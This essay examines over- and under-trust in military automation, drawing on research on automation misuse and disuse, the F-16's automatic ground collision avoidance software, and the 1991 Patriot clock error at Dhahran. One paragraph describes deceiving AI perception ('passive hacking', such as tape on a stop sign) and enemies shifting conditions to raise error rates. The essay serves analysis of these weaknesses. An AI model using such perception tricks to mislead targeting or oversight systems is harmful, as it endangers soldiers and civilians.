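# Too little and too much trust in military AI: how each costs lives, and what well-founded trust would require

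## What it means to trust a weapon, and the two ways to be wrong

Many weapons now have automated functions. Software steers aircraft, sorts radar contacts into threats and harmless traffic, proposes targets, and in some weapons selects a target and attacks it. Commanders and operators must decide how much to rely on these functions, and they can be wrong in two ways. They can fail to use a system that would have saved lives, as when a pilot switches off software that would have pulled the aircraft out of a dive, blacks out and flies into the ground. Or they can rely on a system more than its performance justifies and kill people by mistake, as when an air-defence crew accepts a computer's label of "missile" for an approaching aircraft and shoots down a friendly jet.

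Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when a failure would do harm. Reliance is what people actually do with the system, whether or not they trust it. Dependability is how well the system performs its task without harmful failure under stated conditions. People over-trust a system when they trust it more than its dependability justifies in the conditions of use, and under-trust it when they trust it less than that. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's dependability as conditions change.

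People's trust in a machine often doesn't match their reliance on it. In *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on how people depend on machines, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic mode but have no time to switch it on, or a crew may distrust one but run it under orders. So a log showing that the crew followed the machine every time is evidence of reliance but only weak evidence of trust.

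### Misuse and disuse

The usual names for the two errors come from research on civilian automation. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of it "disuse". Lee and See give examples of both. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected the automated controllers, so the mills lost much of the benefit of installing them. Disuse is easier to overlook because it often results only in a missed benefit, while misuse tends to cause an accident that investigators can examine.

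Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the real danger is. Suppose a warning system checks 10,000 radar contacts, one of which is a real threat, and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the harmless ones. The crew then hears about a hundred false alarms for every true one and could understandably stop listening, even though the system is right about 99 percent of harmless contacts.

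In the same paper, "abuse" is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the people who must work with it, leaving the operator to do whatever the machine does not. This encourages both misuse and disuse. Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of military AI, said in a conversation with the Carnegie Council that an organisation can own the best system in the world and still fail to use it as its designers intended if its culture and training have not prepared anyone for it.

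Military researchers adopted this vocabulary early. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, starts from the finding that operators both under-use automated aids and rely on them too much. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), on automation and nuclear weapons, contrasts a "trust gap", in which people refuse to depend on a machine that outperforms them in benchmark tests, with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing other available evidence. The evidence that soldiers have a trust gap is weaker than the term implies. When researchers reported one for remotely piloted aircraft, other military personnel replied that troops in the field were learning to trust the aircraft.

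### Why an average is not enough

If both errors kill, a user's trust in the machine should match its capability, and advice simply to trust it more or less is not enough. Lee and See plot the user's trust against the system's capability. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, over-trust above it and under-trust below.

A sound overall opinion of the machine is not enough to keep trust near that diagonal. Trust also needs what Lee and See call resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust, and specificity, meaning that it attaches to particular functions and moments. An air-defence operator may be right to trust a radar's reading of an object's height and speed but wrong to trust its identification of whose aircraft it is, and should trust both less once the enemy starts jamming.

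*CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for measuring trust while people use an AI system, defines the error in a user's trust as a signed gap, Δ = H − M, where H estimates the user's trust and M the system's trustworthiness. A gap above some threshold is over-trust, a gap equally far below zero is under-trust, and the threshold should be tighter where the risks are higher. Positive and negative gaps can cancel when averaged. An imaginary detector might be right 95 percent of the time by day and 55 percent by night, which is 75 percent overall if it is used equally in both. An operator who gives it 75 percent trust at all hours has an average gap of zero, but trusts it 20 points too little by day and 20 points too much by night.

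Much research would miss this because, as *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out, it still measures trust with one overall self-report. A trusting temperament does not seem to be the problem either. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 percent of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 percent. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust as the machine's performance changes.

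### Who makes the last decision

How much depends on trust, and whose trust matters, varies with what people still have to do before a weapon fires. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches the academic terms with the official American ones. Under human approval ("in the loop", or semi-autonomous), the weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Under human supervision ("on the loop", or operator-supervised), the weapon can select and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Under full autonomy, nobody intervenes after activation. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions for a person to approve. It belongs in the human approval category, though it is not a weapon.

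An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which a 2026 White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update, defines such weapons in nearly the same way. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the definition had barely changed since 2012, except that it dropped the word "human" before "operator". It explicitly includes weapons supervised by an operator, according to the text in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). American policy therefore counts a weapon that selects its own targets as autonomous even if a human can veto the attack.

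Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can also depend as much on policy as on engineering. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and attack radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s, and Just Security's article calls it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The same article describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on an attack. A change of policy alone could move such a drone into a different category.

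Each of these levels requires trust. A person who approves targets faster than anyone could check them is trusting the software that proposed them. A supervisor trusts that any error will be visible early enough to stop. With full autonomy, the commander has to decide before launch whether to trust the weapon. In Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, the philosopher David Danks argues for a human go/no-go decision at that point, because it may be impossible to recall the weapon afterwards. Yet McFarland (2022), in *Reconciling Trust and Control in the Regulation of Autonomous Military Systems*, found that international talks on regulation focus on control and hardly mention trust.

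The level of control is separate from how the software works. In rule-based automation, engineers write the rules. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), by a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, describes such systems as running on clear, repeatable rules and unambiguous sensor data. After an accident, an investigator can, at least in principle, find the rule that produced it. In machine learning, a program adjusts a large set of internal numbers until its outputs fit a body of examples. No engineer writes the resulting rule and often nobody can state it, so the program's behaviour on inputs unlike the examples is hard to foresee. A rule-based weapon can be fully autonomous, and a machine-learning program can be limited to giving advice. Most of the well-documented military cases from before 2020 concern rule-based automation. Their lessons about people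 carry over to machine learning fairly well, but applying their lessons about software to it requires a separate argument.

### Trusting equipment and trusting a comrade

In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) doubt that soldiers can properly trust an autonomous weapon at all, at least as armies now buy weapons and train people. They distinguish trust as expected reliability from trust that rests on understanding an agent's values, beliefs and dispositions. Their slides on the same argument, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, call these thin and thick trust. Thin trust means knowing what something will do, and it works in known contexts. Thick trust means knowing why, which lets a person predict behaviour in a situation neither party has met before. Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle or a truck, but they need thick trust in one another because a battlefield changes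 quickly and training cannot cover every situation.

On this account, it is hard to have either kind of trust in an autonomous weapon. Roff and Danks have in mind machines that respond to changes in context and plan beyond the immediate goal. Such a machine may do something new even in a familiar setting, so its users cannot fully predict it, and thin trust fails. Thick trust fails because the machine need not have anything like human reasons, and soldiers get no chance to learn whatever it has instead. The paradoxical conclusion in the slides is that more autonomy means less trust. The slides also list three possible remedies, which armies could combine: a specialist handler, as military dogs have; training the weapon together with its whole unit; and a new development and purchasing process that leaves everyone involved understanding the machine.

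This argument applies only to these planning machines, which the slides place in the near future. A munition that only searches for radar transmitters is far more predictable, and its users can have thin trust in it within its tested conditions, the range of settings, targets and durations in which someone has measured its performance. Some kinds of unpredictability also matter more than others. Danks's example in Increment is a robot ordered to clear a room of hostile forces, whose user knows neither its route nor what it will treat as hostile. Not knowing the route may be harmless, but not knowing what the robot will treat as hostile is disqualifying. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* argues similarly from the laws of war that unpredictability restricts how, when and where an army may use such a weapon, but does not support a blanket verdict on all of them.

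Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, goes further and argues that trust doesn't require seeing inside the machine, since soldiers trust other people, who are opaque too. On Wood's view, a system that performs as intended across a great many test conditions earns trust in its capability and reliability, and one that consistently holds back when targets are unclear also earns something like moral trust. The user needs to know the system the way a handler knows a dog, well enough to sense when it is about to misbehave. This comparison is the weakest part of the case, because a dog usually gives some sign that a person can learn to read, whereas an image classifier facing something unlike its training examples can return a wrong label with high confidence. Tests therefore answer Roff and Danks only to the extent that test conditions resemble those of the war.

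Wood's distinction between performance and morality still holds despite that objection. One system may find and hit enemy vehicles very reliably but take no account of the civilians beside them, while another may strike less reliably because its designers built in restraint. Ranking the two on a single scale of trustworthiness hides the most important difference between them.

### An invented example

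In this invented example, a force could use an automated system on 1,000 occasions. Without the system, expected deaths are 0.10 per occasion, or an average of one death in every ten occasions. With it, they fall to 0.04 on the 800 familiar occasions, which resemble the tested conditions, and rise to 0.30 on the 200 unfamiliar ones.

| Policy | Deaths on 800 familiar occasions | Deaths on 200 unfamiliar occasions | Total |
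|---|---|---|---|
| Never use the system | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Always use it | 32 | 60 | 92 |
| Use it only where it helps | 32 | 20 | 52 |

The best policy is to use the system only in conditions where expected deaths with it are lower than without it. Someone who looks only at totals will conclude that the system saves eight lives and order everyone to use it. That order leads to 40 more deaths than the best policy, all of them on unfamiliar occasions. A ban leads to 48 more deaths than the best policy, all on familiar occasions.

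To follow the rule, a crew must be able to tell the conditions apart. If it uses the system on 800 occasions, the correct number, but chooses them at random, expected deaths are 93.6, slightly more than if it always used the system. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes an equivalent distinction for people who receive advice from AI. It divides the shortfall from the best possible result into reliance loss, which comes from following the machine too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. All 41.6 of the random crew's unnecessary deaths are discrimination loss. A crew that misjudged a quarter of the occasions of each type would still reduce expected deaths to 74.

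The example also shows why a single death does not prove over-trust. A crew that used the system on a familiar day and suffered one of the 32 remaining deaths made the better choice but was unlucky. Research on AI advice often defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) does. By that standard, the crew might seem to have relied on the system too much.

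### Where the arithmetic stops helping

The system changes who dies. Suppose that on the familiar occasions the 80 deaths without the system are soldiers on a base, and the 32 deaths with it are passengers in airliners that the system mistook for missiles. Using the system is still right under the rule, even though it moves the danger from soldiers to civilians. Enemy deaths are even harder to include in the sum. Counting them like any others would make every effective weapon look worse, but leaving them out would give no weight to the death of a soldier who is trying to surrender. The mission also matters. Wood observes that a highly lethal drone may suit a regular army at war but be useless, even untrustworthy, to peacekeepers.

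Commanders also seldom know the rates, and finding them requires measurement under realistic conditions. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, extend this objection to the whole idea of calibration, which they say assumes that someone can tell whether an output was correct, that the standard of correctness doesn't change, and that the possible choices and outcomes are known in advance. They single out Guo and colleagues' framework as one that works only once the decision problem is settled. The objection applies much more strongly to judging whether an attack is worth the harm to civilians than to factual questions, such as whether an aircraft is friendly, which investigators can often answer later.

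In war, an opponent also tries to change the rates. Danks calls tricking a system by altering what it perceives "passive hacking", as when tape on a stop sign makes a self-driving car's software read it as a speed limit. In the invented example, always using the system results in fewer deaths than never using it only while unfamiliar occasions make up less than about 23 percent. An enemy who pushed that share to 30 percent would raise the deaths from constant use to 118. Danks also doubts that the system can be relied on to detect the change, because AI developers are better at building systems that are reliable in particular contexts than systems that recognise which context they are in.

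Finally, the number of occasions may rise above 1,000. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) warns of behavioural adaptation, in which people take more risks with technology that feels safe. Drivers with anti-lock brakes, for example, went faster and followed other cars more closely, though the paper acknowledges that later research found the link between safety measures and risk-taking less clear-cut than the economist Sam Peltzman first proposed. NDU Press (2020), the publisher of the US National Defense University, carried a similar warning that autonomous weapons might lower the threshold to war. Even the best policy in the example, at 52 deaths per 1,000 occasions, loses its whole advantage if confidence in the system leads the force to act about 1,920 times instead of 1,000.

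## Software that pulls fighter jets away from the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software that takes control of a fighter jet when it is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and gives control back to the pilot. The US Air Force put it into service on the F-16 in September 2014. It is the best-documented example of a life-saving automatic system that military users might have refused. Fighter pilots do not like losing control of their aircraft, even for a few seconds, and they can switch the system off.

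The software is designed to prevent a kind of accident called controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may have become disoriented, concentrated on a target for too long, or passed out in a hard turn that drained blood from the brain. Such crashes cause 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory statement *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). An earlier announcement from the laboratory, *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, gives the same share of deaths but puts the share of F-16 losses at roughly half. Neither gives the years it covers, and the difference may be due to different periods. On either figure, these crashes are unusually deadly, probably because pilots who don't know they are about to crash don't eject.

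### How it works

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, by Niedober, Ho and colleagues, describes how the software works. The software takes the aircraft's position from its navigation system, places it on a digital map of the terrain, and projects the aircraft's path over that map. It also uses the map to build a profile of the ground the aircraft could reach, given its location and current manoeuvre, and compares the path with this profile. If a collision is imminent, the software rolls the aircraft until the wings are level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity), and returns control as soon as the danger has passed.

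Most of the difficulty is in the timing. The software uses a model of the emergency pull-up to estimate the last moment at which pulling up would still keep the jet clear of the ground. It starts the manoeuvre slightly earlier to allow for errors in the model, map and sensors.

To warn the pilot, two arrowheads called chevrons appear at the left and right of the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot, and move towards each other. When they meet, the aircraft pulls up. A pilot who sees them closing can recover manually first. Pilots can also override the automatic manoeuvre, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA.

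### Why a warning was not enough

The Air Force already had ground-warning systems, but a Pentagon review in 2005–06 found that they had not changed the rate of these crashes in fighters. Niedober and colleagues give several reasons. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and a disoriented one may respond wrongly. The warnings also often came when the pilot had the situation under control, so pilots turned them off. This is the disuse caused by false alarms that Parasuraman and Riley described, although many of these alarms were false only from the pilot's point of view. The ground really was close, but the pilot knew that and intended to pull up a moment later. Engineers call such an alarm, or an automatic manoeuvre that comes too soon, a nuisance activation.

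In 1997 the developers ran flight tests to find out what "too soon" meant. Pilots flew towards terrain under various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. Earlier work had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but these tests used time instead. A single rule fitted the results well: pilots accepted a recovery that began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up could still avoid the ground.

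Some invented figures show why an alarm's margin works better when set in time than in height. A jet descending at 200 metres per second loses 300 metres in 1.5 seconds, while one descending at 20 metres per second loses only 30. An alarm with a 300-metre margin would suit the first pilot but annoy the second, who would still have 15 seconds to spare.

The same tests ruled out a better warning system. Earlier research had shown that even an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds' warning to begin a proper recovery reliably, but pilots regard a warning as a nuisance if it comes more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment to pull up. No warning could meet both limits, so the developers automated the recovery to remove the pilot's reaction time. An automatic pull-up takes more control from the pilot than a warning does, but it can wait until the pilot would have pulled up anyway.

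The order of the design requirements followed the same reasoning. First, the system must do no harm, which includes never exceeding the limits of the aircraft or the pilot. Second, it must not interfere with low flying, weapons delivery, air combat or close formation. Third, it must prevent collisions. Where the second and third requirements conflict, the designers chose to miss an occasional crash rather than disturb the pilot. This probably saves more lives, because pilots can switch off a system that disturbs them, and it then prevents no crashes.

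### Thirty years of development

Work on the system began in 1984, using the AFTI/F-16, an experimental version of the jet. The first version measured height with a radar altimeter and worked only in a limited range of flight conditions. From 1985 to 1997 the system stayed on that one aircraft to support other tests, and nobody funded it as a main line of research. Versions built between 1990 and 1992 added the digital terrain map.

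Accounts differ on when the system was ready. *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article for the Air Force's magazine, states that it was fully functional when the Air Force halted the programme in the early 1990s. Niedober and colleagues' more detailed history shows that a version covering the full range of flight did not fly until 1998. The later date is more convincing because the nuisance tests that set the system's central requirement took place only in 1997. The system entered service 16 years after the 1998 flight.

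A lack of money explains part of the delay. By 1996 the Air Force had run out of funds for the project, so the developers looked abroad, and Sweden joined them for the nuisance tests and the full version. But restarting the work in 2006–07 took only $2.5 million, though testing and installation cost more later. Such a small first payment suggests that the Air Force had delayed more because the system was a low priority than because it could not afford it.

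Distrust helps explain the system's low priority. For *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues interviewed test pilots, who described a belief among some decision-makers that good pilots don't crash, or even that flying into the ground "weeds out the weak". Combat equipment also tended to get money before safety equipment, so the system's supporters began to promote it as both. This is evidence about the people who controlled budgets, and it does not show that ordinary F-16 pilots had rejected the system, since their aircraft did not yet have it.

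Bad statistics helped the doubters. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the programme and found that the study he had received counted accidents but left out hours flown. Without those hours, nobody can calculate an accident rate or compare one cause or aircraft with another. When Mapes added them, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or could not react at all, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure. He estimated that every dollar spent on the system would save $65 in replacement aircraft.

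His review coincided with pressure from the Secretary of Defense, who in May 2003 ordered the armed services to halve their accidents. The 2005–06 review found that fighters could meet the target only with Auto GCAS. A new test programme ran from 2008 to 2010, and fitting the software to production F-16s took until 2014.

Older computers help explain why some jets had to wait, but they don't fully explain the delay. The Air Force approved the software for F-16s with compatible digital computers, and more than 600 of the later models, Blocks 40 and 50, had it by 2016. The older Block 30 jets had only just finished their flight tests when Lockheed Martin said it expected them to get the software in 2020. Air & Space Forces Magazine has reported tests of a hybrid flight control computer that lets older F-16s run digital applications.

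Developers needed at least the first fourteen of the thirty years to build a system that worked throughout the jet's range of flight, though they might have needed fewer with steady funding. Testing and installation took the last six. Distrust and low priority delayed the system most from 1998 until the money arrived in 2006–07. People died in ground collisions during that time, including the test pilot Aaron George and the photographer Judson Brohmer, whose jet lacked the system. They were killed in 2001, the year the developers finished demonstrating it to the Air Force's combat command. A later commander of George's squadron, quoted by Air Force Reserve Command, said that an automatic pull-up could have saved them.

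The F-35 received the system in 2019. The US Navy is about to begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reports that Israel's defence ministry has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to equip its F-16s with a system that takes over when a crash threatens, even if the pilot is unconscious.

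### The test record and the lives saved

By the end of testing in autumn 2010, the system had performed 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. This record makes frequent failure unlikely in similar flying but can't show that the system never fails. Another common figure, 98 percent, is the share of past ground collisions that the designers expected the system to be able to prevent.

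Shapiro describes one of the first saves in service. A student pilot passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, and his jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds while the instructor, in another aircraft, shouted to him to recover. With less than four seconds left before impact, the software rolled the F-16 upright and made it climb. The first save was earlier, over Syria, and the Air Force announced it in February 2015.

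The latest dated official count is 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020. (One aircraft can carry two pilots.) The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and Lockheed Martin's undated page lists 13 pilots and 12 aircraft.

The software saved eleven pilots in just under six years, or nearly two a year. At that rate, it would have saved about fifteen more during the delay of eight or so years after 1998. This is a rough guess, because it assumes the Air Force would have equipped as many jets and flown them in the same way.

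The system has also saved lives faster than the Air Force expected. In 2016 the Air Force forecast that it would save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service, and it passed the figure for lives within about four years. The forecast may have been low, or some pilots may now take risks they would once have avoided, so that the system rescues them from situations it helped to create. The number of saves is consistent with both explanations, so a better measure would be the rate of ground collisions per flying hour before and after fielding. Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot at the Air Force Research Laboratory, has said that the system "essentially solved" ground collisions on the Block 40 and 50 jets, which suggests that any extra risk-taking has not cancelled the benefit.

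### What the pilots thought

Researchers began studying pilots' trust in the system before it entered service. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, gave 15 experimental test pilots an online survey, interviewed them for 20 to 60 minutes each and looked for common themes. The strongest influence on trust was that the system avoided false alarms. The pilots became much more accepting of the system once they no longer feared it would interfere. They also valued its reliability in tests, the notice the chevrons gave, and a recovery manoeuvre that matched their training.

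In Koltai and colleagues' fuller account of the same pilots, most said they would be comfortable with level 7 on a ten-level scale of automation, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. Pilots who had seen the system work could apparently accept losing control for a moment. Eleven of them also marked their first and latest trust on a graph of trust against the system's capability, much like the one Lee and See use. They began well below the diagonal, trusting the system less than its capability warranted, and ended slightly below it. The 15 engineers whom Niedober and colleagues surveyed also ended up slightly too cautious. Both groups described this as "healthy skepticism" and regarded it as part of their profession.

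These graphs are weaker evidence of calibration than they look. Each person estimated both their own trust and the system's capability, so a mark near the diagonal shows only that the two estimates matched, and both could be wrong. The test pilots were also an unusual group. They had worked on the system for a median of two and a half years, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this involvement may have biased the pilots in its favour.

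Some of the same interviews pointed to possible disuse. Several pilots thought the system would help their colleagues but said they themselves were too good to need it. A rumour that the system did not work was based on the crash of an aircraft that did not have it installed. Pilots also said they would trust a new technology more readily if another pilot presented it to them, rather than a manager or an engineer.

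There were signs of over-trust too. Three of the 15 pilots said the system would change how they flew, and one reported being more comfortable flying lower with it. The chevrons might encourage this, because pilots could use them to judge how much lower they could go. Test pilots who worked on development generally wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested the system for operational use generally wanted them on. Both positions were reasonable, because the chevrons help pilots predict what the system will do but also make it easier to rely on it for something its designers never intended.

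After the system entered service, researchers surveyed 142 operational F-16 pilots online about their attitudes to it. The pilots' trust was related to human factors, what they had learned about the system and the situation in which they used it. Only about 12 percent of them, about 17 pilots, had experienced an activation. The others must have formed their opinions largely from training, reputation and uneventful flights. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* used the survey to test a model of technology acceptance. Such models usually explain people's willingness to use a technology by how useful and easy to use they find it.

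*AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) described plans for a four-year field study of pilots, starting with visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reported on the first year of interviews. Pilots generally liked the system, and the researchers judged their trust appropriate. News of lives saved strengthened that trust. When something went wrong, pilots tended to blame the hardware, which helped protect the software's reputation whether or not they were right. To the researchers' surprise, pilots said that an activation did not harm anyone's reputation, so the old belief about weeding out the weak seems to have lost some influence. The study also found that the chevrons could change how pilots flew on operations, as the test pilots had feared.

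Interviews and surveys measure trust better than they measure reliance. Flight records of how often pilots switched the system off, and how low they flew with it on, would show more directly whether pilots commonly relied on it too little or too much.

### How far the lesson applies to weapons

When Auto GCAS pulls up without cause, it usually just spoils a manoeuvre and annoys the pilot, but an air-defence system that fires without cause may kill the crew of a friendly aircraft. The F-16 pilot who decides whether to leave Auto GCAS on also bears most of the risk of deciding wrongly, whereas people who operate weapons mostly impose that risk on others. We can therefore infer little from pilots' acceptance of the software about whether a weapon's operators would be cautious enough on behalf of the people it might hit.

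The task is also narrow. The software only has to predict whether the aircraft will hit the ground, and it does so with rules based on known physics and a stored map. An enemy may jam navigation signals, but the terrain doesn't change. Software that must tell an enemy from an ally or a civilian has much weaker evidence to work with, and some of the people it observes are trying to deceive it.

Success was also unusually easy to confirm. After the student pilot's rescue, his instructor could not tell at first whether the software had flown the jet or the student had woken up in time. They found out by watching the head-up display recording. An army that has attacked the wrong building may have no such recording, and the people who could correct the mistake may be dead.

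Weapon designers can copy the method of asking users what counts as interference and measuring it in realistic conditions. Auto GCAS's solution, waiting until the last moment, is harder to copy. It works for the jet because a last-moment pull-up is as effective as an earlier one, and by then there is little doubt that the jet would otherwise crash. A missile-defence crew has to fire while the target is still some distance away, because the interceptor needs time to reach it, and the crew may not yet know what the target is.

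## The Patriot missile system in 1991 and 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, and 18 countries operate it, according to *Patriot*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS. Its failures have killed people in opposite ways. In 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia did not fire at an Iraqi missile that then killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing the three people on board. The software in both wars was rule-based and used no machine learning.

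### How a battery finds and fires at a target

A battery has one radar, a control station for the crew and about eight launchers. Six batteries usually make up a battalion, whose headquarters coordinates them. The radar sends out pulses, and each echo gives an object's position. The computer works out the object's height, speed and direction from a series of echoes, called a track.

The computer then classifies the track, mainly by how the object is flying. It also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio exchange in which an aircraft answers a coded query to show that it is friendly. The possible labels include aircraft, cruise missile, ballistic missile and anti-radiation missile. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar transmissions, so a crew that sees one approaching has reason to think the crew itself is the target.

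Before launch, the computer calculates where the interceptor should meet the target. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the battery then radios corrections to the interceptor in flight until the interceptor's own radar takes over for the final approach.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort an interceptor in flight. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), automatic mode gives them few other ways to influence an engagement. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s.

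Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have accepted a high risk of firing at the wrong target. Patriot works lower down, in airspace full of friendly and civilian aircraft. When the Army fielded it in 1984, the official guidance was not to use the automatic mode. The guidance changed in 1991 because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a crew to manage each step of an engagement.

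### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit an army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base did not try to intercept it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a US General Accounting Office report to Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

The Army had designed Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. It expected batteries to move often and run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, they stayed in fixed positions, ran for days and faced missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound.

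When the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be next and examines only the echoes from a small region around that point, called the range gate. If an object appears inside the gate, the system confirms it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. The prediction depends on the object's velocity and the time of the last detection, so an error in the time moves the gate.

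The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To convert the count into seconds, the computer multiplied it by one tenth, which has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. In binary, one tenth is 0.000110011..., with the last four digits repeating forever. The computer could hold only 24 bits, so it cut off the rest. GAO's figures imply that each tick lost about 0.0000000954 seconds, which adds up to about 0.343 seconds over the 3.6 million ticks in 100 hours.

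| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The last column is the clock error multiplied by a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. The same report gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,700 metres per second. At that lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still far too much. Army officials said that Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which happened after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, so its gate had shifted about five times as far as that limit.

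A slow clock alone should not have made the gate drift steadily. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* starts from the same timing errors, after 8 and 100 hours, and in both cases the clock was wrong by about one part in a million. The computer needs only the short interval between two moments to predict a missile's movement. If it converts both times in the same way, subtracting one from the other removes almost all of the error. For the gate to drift as it did, the program must have been comparing times converted with different precision.

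### What the operators knew about long running times

The Army learned of the problem on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, when its Patriot office in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The shift was proportional to running time, so officials could have calculated with a single multiplication that the system would fail after about 20 hours. GAO found that they never did. They assumed that other users, unlike the Israelis, did not run their batteries for eight hours or more at a time.

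They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they sent Patriot users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the gate and that a software change was on its way. They did not specify how many hours of running would be too long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

According to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, the Army did not prioritize the upgrade because specialists discounted the possibility of such long running times. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime, but that does not explain why the message was vague. Restarting the system reset the clock and took 60 to 90 seconds, so an instruction to restart every few hours would probably have removed the danger without new software.

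By the definition used here, the crew over-trusted the battery, because it was less dependable after 100 hours than they had reason to believe. But they could not have corrected their trust by being more sceptical or alert, because the people with the relevant evidence were in Huntsville. The crew could not tell from the warning that 100 hours was dangerous, and the screen would not have shown a missile that the computer had failed to track.

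That evidence came from Israel because American commanders had decided not to attach external data recorders to their Patriots, fearing that the recorders might shut the system down. As a result, they had less information about the weapon.

The Army nevertheless came out of the war very confident in Patriot. The system's record against Scuds was in dispute for years. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) describes the dispute and reviews two official Army studies and a rival analysis by two MIT scientists. Hawley also heard reports of near misses with friendly aircraft while Patriot was in automatic mode. In his account, self-congratulation led to complacency and then to unjustified reliance on that mode.

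### The Tornado

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of the interceptions were successful and the ninth probably was. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Patriot's other two engagements brought down friendly aircraft.

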